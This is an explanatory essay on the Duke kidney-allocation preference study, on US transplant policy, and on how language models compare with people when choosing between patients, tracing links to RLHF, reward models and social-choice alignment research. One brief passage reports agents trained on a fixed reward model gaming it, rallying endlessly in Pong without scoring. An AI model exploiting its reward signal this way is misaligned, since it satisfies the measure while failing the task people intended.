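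Impartiality doesn't settle the dispute about age. Someone who counts every year of life equally is impartial, and so is someone who gives every patient an equal chance. They disagree about what equal treatment requires, and they could still disagree if both became more impartial.

The most serious difficulty is a moral error that people would still defend after learning more and thinking calmly. Sinnott-Armstrong says in the interviews that many people a century ago saw nothing wrong with a husband raping his wife, and that they were mistaken. If their view would have survived that reflection, a method that relied on their own standards would have kept it. He also thinks that communities may reasonably differ over whether criminal records should count, but says it would be horrendous if a state refused kidneys to Black patients. He doesn't make that limit depend on what the state's residents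 would say after correction, so it comes from outside the method.

Researchers can correct some mistakes without deciding whether consequences or duties matter more, but they still need some moral assumptions. They need a view about which facts are relevant and what impartiality means, and probably some firm limits on what a majority may choose. These assumptions are more modest than a complete moral theory. Researchers could publish them for others to dispute, just as an exchange would have to publish its weights.

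### Public priorities in American policy

The US transplant network has asked the public to weigh priorities too. Its plan, called continuous distribution, gives each patient a single score that combines medical urgency, expected benefit, distance from the donor and other factors. Older systems sorted patients into groups first, so a small difference in one factor, such as distance, could outweigh everything else. The plan covers organs from deceased donors, not kidney exchanges.

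Lungs came first, in March 2023. At launch, urgency and expected survival after the transplant each counted for 25% of the maximum score. Being a child counted for 20%, being biologically hard to match 15%, efficient transport 10% and having been a living donor 5%. Within months the network raised the points for type O patients because they were getting fewer transplants than it had intended.

In early 2022 the network invited patients, professionals and other members of the public to compare goals for kidney allocation two at a time and say how much more one mattered than the other, which the Duke survey hadn't asked. The committees had drawn up the list of goals, and it didn't include drinking, dependents or criminal records. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* presents public input as one part of the work, alongside decisions on how to measure each attribute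 and plans for computer modelling.

This is closer to what Rogowski and John recommend than the Duke study is, because the committees could question the public's answers and test their consequences before writing a rule. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, by Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), argues that the tools for this kind of testing had advanced little since policymakers began using simulations in 1995.

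The kidney plan has not become policy. In July 2025, HRSA ordered the network to pause all new work on continuous distribution, according to the agency's *Modernization in Action*. HRSA was concerned that a growing number of organs were going to patients out of order. At the meeting with patient representatives, officials said that compliance tended to fall after new allocation rules took effect, though they didn't claim to have proved that the rules caused this. They also rejected the idea that skipping patients was necessary to keep organs from going to waste, since the share of unused organs had risen over the same years. Another reason for the pause was that the network had run down its financial reserves.

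One committee member passed on patients' fears that they would miss a match because of the pause. HRSA couldn't give a date for resuming. According to OPTN (2026), proposals to deal with out-of-order allocation were still conceptual in January 2026 and had yet to go through legal analysis and public comment. A new kidney score was therefore unlikely to be in use by the end of the year.

Lungs are still allocated by continuous distribution, and the dispute over who sets the weights continues. OPTN (2026) reported that by February 2026 the network's board had changed the lung policy through an emergency procedure, with public comment to follow within six months. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, complained that patients had no date for the change and raised concerns about how the lung committee's unanimous recommendations were treated.

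The pause shows that any set of public values, including Duke's, can affect patients only if hospitals follow the score based on it. An HRSA official said that people disregard the lung rules when the model doesn't seem to work.

No kidney exchange is known to have adopted the Duke weights. OPTN committees write the policy for the American national exchange. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) lists one active project on exchanges that July, which dealt with blood-type matching and when to re-examine donors.

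## Do language models make the choices that people made?

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including writing about fairness, medicine and blame, so they might make the same choices as the Duke participants without being shown a survey. John Dickerson, who co-wrote the kidney study, tested this with Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce of Pennsylvania State University. They posted their paper, *Who Gets the Kidney?*, in May 2025 and presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

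*Who Gets the Kidney?* reused questions and answers from three Duke studies: 28 pairs from the kidney study, 14 pairs from the study of indecision, and the repeated pairs from the study of stability. The nine models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models had surpassed all of them by late 2026. The human answers came from survey participants with no specified medical training, although Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) presented the results as a comparison between chatbots and doctors.

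### Agreement and spread

The 14 pairs described patients by age, daily drinks and number of dependents. The team ran each model on all the pairs 60 times. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependents. When nothing else differed, GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependents, as people did, while Claude favoured the patient with fewer.

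The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 cases, people chose against the majority 17.3% of the time, and the models did so between 0.2% (Llama) and 6.2% (Claude) of the time. The team seems to have compared each model's answers with that model's own majority, because doing so with the detailed results reproduces the published figure for seven of the eight models listed. A low figure therefore doesn't mean that a model agreed with people. In the three cases where the patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude chose the patient with fewer in 65%, 82% and 92% of its runs. Those choices alone put about 17% of all its answers at odds with most people.

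On the pairs from the stability studies, the models matched people wherever nearly everyone agreed. On the contested pairs, most models often chose the patient most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. But disagreeing with the majority means little when the majority is small. On one of these pairs, people split 53 to 47, so a model that chose the less popular patient made the same choice as almost half of them.

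### Which attribute comes first?

The team gave each model all 28 pairs of the eight profiles 30 times and ranked the profiles by how often the model chose them. Every model's ranking had the same top two profiles as people's (YRH and YRC) and the same bottom two (OFH and OFC). The table shows the order of the four in between. The last two columns are calculated from the published win rates and are accurate to about a percentage point.

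| Who chose | Order of the middle four | Younger patient chosen when ages differed | Lighter drinker chosen when drinking differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | YFH, ORH, YFC, ORC | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | YFH, ORH, YFC, ORC | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | YFH, ORH, YFC, ORC | 88% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ORH, YFH, ORC, YFC | 85% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | ORH, YFH, ORC, YFC | 82% | 87% |
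| GPT-4o | ORH, YFH, ORC, YFC | 77% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ORH, ORC, YFH, YFC | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ORH, ORC, YFH, YFC | 77% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | YFH, YFC, ORH, ORC | 96% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | YFH, YFC, ORH, ORC | 97% | 78% |

The last four models each based almost all their choices on a single attribute. The DeepSeek models nearly always chose the younger patient, and Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always chose the lighter drinker. The team contrasts this rigidity with people's more flexible judgments.

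Some of these rankings are fragile. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human order only narrowly, with YFH winning 60% of its comparisons and ORH 58%, and the order reversed when the team raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. In most runs, the models' input included their earlier answers. Without them, GPT-4o and Claude put age first instead of drinking. Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient came first in the question when comparing a young heavy drinker with an old light drinker in equal health, and priorities that depend on the layout of the questions are hard to call a moral view.

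### Would a model rather flip a coin?

When the team added the option of flipping a coin to the 14 cases, the models rarely chose it, although people had chosen it about 30% of the time. Claude chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. The team then replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models rarely chose those either.

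Newer models gave almost the opposite result on a different set of questions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from a Duke study of responsibility. Two patients needed the same kidney. Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs before being diagnosed, but had since stopped, while patient A had no such habit. They were otherwise identical, and a doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant. People gave the kidney to patient A 67.6% of the time, whereas the models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials.

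In a related set of questions, models and people held patients like B equally responsible for their habit, with an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. But the models thought it much more unfair to decide on that basis, rating the unfairness at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. The models were also more lenient towards patients who could not have known the risk, which made little difference to people. The models' preference for a lottery weakened when they answered each question without the earlier questions and answers in view, but they still chose randomly 64% of the time.

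Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to the scenarios. In the earlier cases, the patients differed in ways that people commonly treat as relevant to allocation, such as age, dependents and general health, so a model had a legitimate basis for preferring one patient. In the new cases, they differed only in past conduct. This explanation is plausible, but only Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies, so differences between models may account for part of the change. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports a similar leaning in 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, which put justice ahead of the other principles of medical ethics, such as benefit to the patient.

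The kidney study left open whether people pass over heavy drinkers because they expect the new kidney to fail sooner. Blame seems to be part of the reason, because two thirds of people here still chose the patient without the harmful habit when the patients had the same prospects.

### Training models on people's answers

For *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the team also tried to bring models' choices closer to people's by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on new examples. The team used four smaller models that anyone can download, and trained a much smaller set of added weights without changing the original ones.

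The examples came from the larger survey in the indecision study, in which 132 people judged 40 pairs each. The models trained on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and the team tested them on the other 10. It then repeated the exercise with another 132 people, who could also flip a coin. For comparison, it fitted a small neural network and a decision tree to the same answers. The table shows the share of test answers that each program predicted correctly:

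| Program | Had to choose: before | Had to choose: after | Could flip a coin: before | Could flip a coin: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

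Training on a few thousand examples clearly helped. But when people had to choose, even the best language model, Qwen, only did about as well as a decision tree that uses at most four yes-or-no questions about the patients. The gap between them was about 12 answers out of 1,320. Anything Qwen had learned about morality in its earlier training gave it no visible advantage in predicting these choices.

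The models also began to flip coins after fine-tuning, but more than 60% of their flips were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The team concludes that the models hadn't learned the finer points of human judgment. But the training made these very hard to learn, because each example described the two patients without identifying the person who was answering. Of the 132 people who could flip a coin, 26 never did, while others did so often. A program given only the patients' descriptions can't tell these people apart, and when people disagree about a pair, no single prediction can be right for all of them.

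Another of the team's experiments supports this explanation. They fitted a separate small neural network to 20 of each person's answers and used it to predict that person's other 20. These personal networks were 82.4% accurate when people had to choose and 76.1% accurate when they could flip a coin, compared with 76.6% and 66.6% for the network trained on everyone's answers. Personal networks can pick the right answer and still be badly overconfident, which is why similar ones did poorly when McElfresh and colleagues scored the networks' probabilities. Fitting a separate decision tree to each person's answers improved accuracy much less, and only when people could flip a coin.

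Language models couldn't make the same use of a person's answers when these were only included in the prompt. The team gave eight models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to answer the remaining questions as that person would. When people had to choose, the models' accuracy ranged from 54 to 64% without the examples and from 51 to 64% with them.

### One model and a crowd

The team treats the models' lack of variety as a form of misalignment. But it compared 60 answers from one model with answers from 60 different people. Most of the variety in the human answers may come from differences between people, and there is no reason to expect those differences from a single model.

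In the Duke stability studies, a person departed from their own usual answer, on average, about 1% of the time on easy pairs and 5 to 14% of the time on hard ones. The models departed from theirs 0.2 to 6.2% of the time. The comparison is rough because the pairs were different, but it suggests that a model's answers vary about as much as those of one fairly decisive person.

The same problem affects the claim that people balance attributes more flexibly. If 60% of people always went by age, then drinking, then health, and the other 40% always went by drinking, then age, then health, nobody would be weighing one attribute against another. Yet across all 28 pairs, YFH would win 60% of its comparisons, ORH 54%, YFC 46% and ORC 40%, which is the order the Duke participants produced. Each person would be as rigid as the DeepSeek models or Llama, and only their combined choices would look balanced.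 Real people may well be more flexible, as some of the Duke interviewees were when they gave patients points, but the win rates can't show this.

Dickerson and his co-authors anticipate the objection and reply that they aren't treating a model as a population. They argue that because people repeatedly put questions to the same deployed model, it matters whether its pattern of answers matches the pattern of human judgment. They add that their experiment with individuals' answers shows that a model's random variation can't stand in for differences between people.

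Their reply is strongest when many people rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have to choose between a YFH and an ORH patient, and 400 of them would choose the older one. If all 1,000 follow a model that always chooses the younger patient, none of the older patients will get a kidney, whereas one rigid doctor would affect only one of the 1,000 decisions. This is a reasonable concern about many people using one system, even if the model is no more rigid than the average doctor, but it doesn't show that the model reasons less flexibly than a person.

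Sixty near-identical answers from one model aren't 60 independent opinions, and the same is true of the many answers that each person gave in the Duke surveys. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this in their later study and base their main comparisons on averages for each model set-up.

### Should a model copy the public's disagreement?

Other researchers compare models with groups of people in much the same way. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments of it, then compared the proportions of each answer. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that the gaps between models and people were largest where people disagreed most, and that all 25 models chose from too narrow a range of actions. But the researchers state that they are not arguing that an assistant should pick its advice at random from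 the range of public opinion.

That caution is reasonable. If a model copied a 60–40 split by sampling, two hospital committees that asked about the same two patients might get opposite recommendations, and neither would learn that the public was divided. Random draws suit an exchange better, as with Freedman's drawn weights, provided everyone knows that a draw is taking place.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. A model can present the range of views people hold, answer faithfully from a viewpoint the user specifies, or reproduce how common each answer is. Varied answers don't necessarily achieve the first aim, because they may reflect the model's uncertainty rather than views anyone holds. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) pursues the third aim but accepts that the other two may be just as valuable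 in other settings.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (2026) made models less certain by adding randomness inside them while they answered, and found that the models' moral choices moved closer to people's. This may improve a score based on matching proportions, but a user still wouldn't learn why people disagree or which considerations divide them.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends that systems show several plausible recommendations with accurate frequencies, and let users see and review cases where the system declines to choose. This advice is closer to reporting disagreement than to imitating it. A model could report disagreement while giving the same answer every time, for example that about 60% of people would choose the younger patient and 40% the older. The experiments didn't test whether models can do that, because they had each model make its own choice and never had it estimate how people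 would divide.

It is also unclear whether people want a machine to choose as they would. HKU Law's *Benjamin Chen and Xinyu Xie on The Alignment Target Problem* (2026) describes research in which people sometimes judged humans and AI systems differently. Participants in the kidney study imagined giving out the kidney themselves. Some of them might accept a person's decision to favour the lighter drinker but object to the same decision from a machine.

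## What did later work on AI alignment take from the project?

The companies behind most of those language models trained them partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the Duke team also used for choices between patients. The evidence suggests that this way of training chatbots did not come from the kidney study, despite the resemblance. The study has influenced alignment research mainly through two of its authors, Freedman and Conitzer.

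### The same formula, a month apart

Freedman finished her thesis, which contains the scores, in May 2017. In June, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind posted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought learning from human comparisons to modern neural networks. They wanted to teach programs tasks that people can recognise but find hard to define. A person watched two short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices, and the program learned to act in ways that earned a high predicted reward. With about 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

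The reward model's prediction has this form:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Here R is the total predicted reward over all the moments in a clip. Replacing e^R with p gives the formula from the kidney study, so a reward is the logarithm of a Bradley-Terry score. YRH then has a reward of 0, YRC of −1.44 and YFH of −2.27. The difference of 0.83 between YRC and YFH gives the same prediction as before, that 70% of choices will favour YRC.

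| | Kidney study | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Descriptions of two patients | Two clips of one to two seconds |
| Answers allowed | Either patient | Either clip, "equally good" or "can't compare" |
| Typical time per choice | About 15 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Number of comparisons | 8,092, covering 28 pairs | 700 for a robot task, 5,500 for an Atari game |
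| When people answered | Once, before any matching | Throughout training |
| What the scores covered | Eight profiles | Anything the program might do |
| What the scores did | Broke ties | Set the program's goal |

The two groups used the same model independently, and neither cites the other. The Duke surveys began the autumn before the June paper, so they can't have come from it, and a thesis finished a month before that paper is an unlikely source for experiments on the scale it reports. Christiano and colleagues credit the model to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, and name work from 2012 on learning from comparisons as the closest forerunner of their own.

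The 2017 reward model and the kidney study also handled difficult answers differently. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't compare". McElfresh and colleagues later found that neither method matched what people did when they had to choose between kidney patients. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make mistakes even on easy questions. Under that assumption, an obvious favourite would lose 5% of its comparisons. YRH lost 6% of its comparisons in the Duke survey, but the kidney study's model did not allow for such mistakes.

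RLHF also differs from the kidney program in how it compares groups. It adds up rewards, which are logarithms of such scores, whereas the kidney program adds the scores themselves. In the earlier contest between two groups of patients, adding the scores put YRH and OFC ahead of YRC and YFH by 1.003 to 0.339. Adding the logarithms reverses the order, with YRC and YFH ahead by −3.71 to −5.89. People in the 2017 experiments compared whole clips, so their answers gave some check on whether adding rewards was reasonable, but the Duke survey provided no such check.

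The biggest difference is that the kidney program handles only the eight profiles that people have judged, while a program trained on a reward model searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward and may find behaviour that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the program changes, which a finished survey doesn't allow.

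### Freedman's work at Berkeley

According to Freedman's CV, she worked as a software engineer in London for two years after Duke. In 2019 she began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety. She joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where she studied how machines learn goals from human feedback and what goes wrong when they rely on wrong assumptions about the people giving it.

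For a while she worked on both subjects, and CHAI (2020) announced that she would present a paper on each at the same conference. One was the kidney paper that drew a different set of weights for each donor. The other, written with Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, was about a robot that learns from a person's choices but is wrong about which options the person had. The kidney survey gives a simple example of this problem. If a program is built on the assumption that people could have asked for a coin flip when they couldn't, it will count forced guesses as real preferences.

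Her next main line of work was about people who differ in how reliable they are. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, start from the fact that most RLHF systems treat all their feedback as coming from one person. They cite three well-known projects in which the people involved disagreed with each other 23 to 37% of the time. Their alternative gives each "teacher" a reliability β and a cost per question. If U is the true value of an option, the chance that a teacher prefers i to j is

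P(i over j) = e^(βU(i)) / (e^(βU(i)) + e^(βU(j))).

In one test, professors advise a program on which kinds of research paper are relevant. Applied papers have a value of 8 and theoretical ones 1. A professor with a β of 0 picks at random, one with a β of 0.01 picks the applied paper 52% of the time, and one with a β of 50 almost always picks it. The program has to decide when to ask, whom to ask, and when to stop asking and act on what it knows. In another test, the "teachers" were medical tests for COVID-19, and the program had to find the best of several vaccine options without spending too much on testing. It succeeded. A program that never tested anybody earned slightly more reward on average but didn't learn which vaccine worked best.

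This method assumes all the teachers have the same values, so it would suit the Duke data poorly. If 60% of people preferred YFH to ORH, it would treat the other 40% as mistaken about a value everyone shared. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people's values sometimes differ and leave that problem to social choice theory. They also warn that reliability estimates could be biased against some groups, whose members the program would then consult less often.

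Freedman gave a talk at Stanford on similar topics. The problems she raised included feedback from people with different expertise and wrong assumptions about people's options, according to CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024).

### The case for explicit voting

By 2024, Conitzer had moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he was affiliated with a lab on cooperation between AI systems. He also held a post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. In December 2023, a workshop in Berkeley brought together voting researchers and AI researchers. Twelve people then wrote a position paper, with Conitzer and Freedman as the first two authors.

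Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that RLHF already combines people's preferences, but does so without anyone having chosen the method. Developers should decide openly who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. The choice of method matters, as an example with 23 voters and three options shows:

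| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count, which RLHF roughly follows, puts C first. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first-place votes and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs puts B first.

The paper proposes several places to add an explicit vote. Developers could ask a jury to rank the possible answers to each question, combine the rankings using a chosen rule, and train the reward model on the result. They could also train a model to predict how a particular person would rate an answer from some facts about that person, then combine the predictions for a representative sample of the public. Or they could leave the language model as it is, have it write many answers to each question, and let simulated people vote on which one the user sees.

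Conitzer and colleagues also discuss which properties of a voting rule matter for chatbots. One is that near-copies of an option shouldn't change the result. Suppose 52% of a group would rather eat at a Chinese restaurant than an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split evenly, with 26% choosing each floor, and the Indian restaurant would then win with 48%. Language models often produce several answers that are nearly the same, so votes could often split this way. The Borda count handles such copies badly.

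The part closest to the kidney study's design treats moral principles as the voters. People would rank answers and say how well each one meets the principles on a fixed list. The system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately, then learn how to combine the ratings. The Duke researchers similarly settled on a short list of considerations and then estimated how much each one counted.

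The paper leaves open whether developers should correct for habits such as indecision, and it warns that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. It doesn't recommend a voting rule for chatbots, and it includes no experiments. Other researchers have since taken up the subject, and by June 2026 there was enough work for Halpern and colleagues to write a survey.

### A jury of reward models

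Freedman later built a version of the simulated vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) starts from the worry that an AI system's values could stay fixed while society's change. She imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project had succeeded in building AI, given it their own values, and seen it used as widely as chatbots are today. Conitzer had raised a similar worry in 2016 about the Duke team's tests.

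Her system first uses many people's comparisons to learn a few shared scoring functions, v₁ to v_K. Each person n has a set of weights for them, and that person's reward model is

Rₙ = wₙ₁v₁ + wₙ₂v₂ + … + wₙ_K v_K.

A language model then writes several answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't affect the result. When society's values change, new participants answer a few of the original questions. The system works out their weights and adds these participants to the jury pool without retraining the scoring functions. According to research she cites, ten comparisons can be enough to estimate one person's weights.

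Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Three quarters of the 16th-century group were traditionalists, who tended to give equality a negative weight, while 70% of the 21st-century group were progressives, who gave it a large positive weight. The choice of jurors and the choice of voting rule could each change the outcome substantially. Because Freedman made up the groups' values, the test shows that the system can respond to a change in values, but not how well it would track a real change. The system may also miss new moral concerns, since changing the weights can't add a concern that the existing scoring functions leave out.

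Like Freedman's 2020 kidney paper, the new system gives each person their own weights. The weights in the 2020 paper applied to age, drinking and health, so anyone could understand them, but Freedman acknowledges that the new system's scoring functions have no obvious meaning.

### A book and a grant from OpenAI

The Duke group also developed the idea of AI as an aid to moral judgment. Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer wrote *Moral AI* (2024), which covers kidney allocation among other subjects, according to heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*. In November 2024, TechCrunch's *OpenAI is funding research into 'AI morality'* reported that OpenAI was paying for some of the group's research, and described the book as being about AI as a "moral GPS" that helps people make better judgments. The Templeton World Charity Foundation had already funded a project with this aim in 2018,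 to reduce the ignorance, confusion and partiality in people's moral judgments.

TechCrunch found the grant in a tax filing by OpenAI's nonprofit arm. A spokesperson said it was part of a three-year, $1 million award for "making moral AI", five times the size of the project's first grant in 2015. eWeek described the goal as algorithms that can predict people's moral judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong, who led the work with Schaich Borg, told TechCrunch that he "will not be able to talk" about it. TechCrunch didn't report why.

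TechCrunch reported that the grant would end in 2025, but Duke University's own record, *Making Moral AI*, gives a period from July 2022 to June 2026. An extension would explain the difference.

One study can be traced to the grant. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, in which 20 people talked through their kidney decisions, acknowledges financial support from OpenAI and Duke. The group published other kidney studies during the same years, including one by Cousins and colleagues that presents a model of kidney choices as a way to improve AI alignment, but timing alone doesn't connect them to the grant. OpenAI is not known to have used any of this research in its products.

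### What stayed behind

The kidney study had three safeguards that general-purpose models lack by default. People chose the features, the program made only one kind of decision, and the scores could never reduce the number of transplants planned for the day.

RLHF was deliberately designed to work without hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues built on earlier systems that used features written by researchers, which limited those systems to fairly simple tasks. A neural network can learn much more complicated goals because it can work from raw images or text. But it can also base its scores on anything in that material, such as an answer's length or a hint about someone's race, whereas the kidney study's scores depended on only three facts about each patient.

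Freedman and colleagues recommended their method for narrow domains in which people know what is morally relevant. They thought a machine would need a broad understanding of the human world to make moral judgments in many settings, and that AI systems at the time didn't have it. Language models now have much more of that understanding. Still, while the Duke team could try to list in advance every consideration that might matter for kidneys, nobody can do that for conversations that could be about any subject.

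RLHF has no close equivalent to the limit on the scores either. Its training aims for a high reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this restrains the training as a whole and doesn't reserve any particular decision for people.

Companies have turned to written principles to fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec sets some firm boundaries, and within them models normally follow the instructions they receive.

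This is closer to the top-down approach that the Duke team rejected, though the document is far from a complete moral theory. The firm boundaries resemble the kidney study's rule about transplants, since both limit what people's preferences can decide. But the kidney rule is a mathematical constraint that the matching program can't break, whereas training only makes a language model likely to stay within a boundary written in words.

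The two approaches also differ in whose values count. The Duke team asked the public for one policy that would apply to every patient. OpenAI sets the boundaries, and within them the person giving instructions has the most influence. That works well when the user is the person mainly affected, but less well for allocating kidneys, where a hospital would give the instructions and the patients would live with the results. OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "help shape". Conitzer and colleagues describe two early attempts to involve the public as more principled than leaving the choice to a few researchers. One was an OpenAI grant programme for democratic input, and the other was an Anthropic experiment in which members of the public contributed to a model's principles.

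### How large was the influence?

Citations suggest that the kidney study had little direct influence on alignment research and more on research into organ allocation:

| Later work | How it refers to the kidney study |
|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues on choosing teachers | Not in the reference list |
| Conitzer and colleagues on social choice | Once, as an example of recruiting people through Mechanical Turk |
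| Freedman on juries of reward models | In the introduction, as an example of AI in organ exchange |
| Zilberstein and colleagues on heart transplants | As an example of asking people to choose between patients, which they argue against |

The second of these is hardly praise, because Conitzer and colleagues add that recruitment deserves more thought. They also cite the Duke study of indecision once, as evidence that people can struggle to give moral input. The third overstates what the kidney study did. Freedman lists it among deployed systems, but no exchange is known to have used its weights.

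These counts could miss some influence, because a researcher can carry a question from one project to the next without citing the first. But Conitzer's interest in voting came before the kidney work. The social choice paper cites articles he wrote with Tuomas Sandholm in 2002 and 2005 about voting and how to ask voters for their preferences. The Duke team also wasn't alone in applying voting to machine morality. Freedman and colleagues credit the idea to several groups, including one that published in 2016.

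Freedman is the more likely example of the project's influence. She encountered the problem of combining people's moral judgments as an undergraduate, returned to it in 2020, and was still working on it in 2026. But the public record doesn't show how much the kidney project led her to that later work. On her website, Freedman describes the project only as previous research supervised by Conitzer, and she lists it alongside her later papers in her CV without saying that one led to the other.
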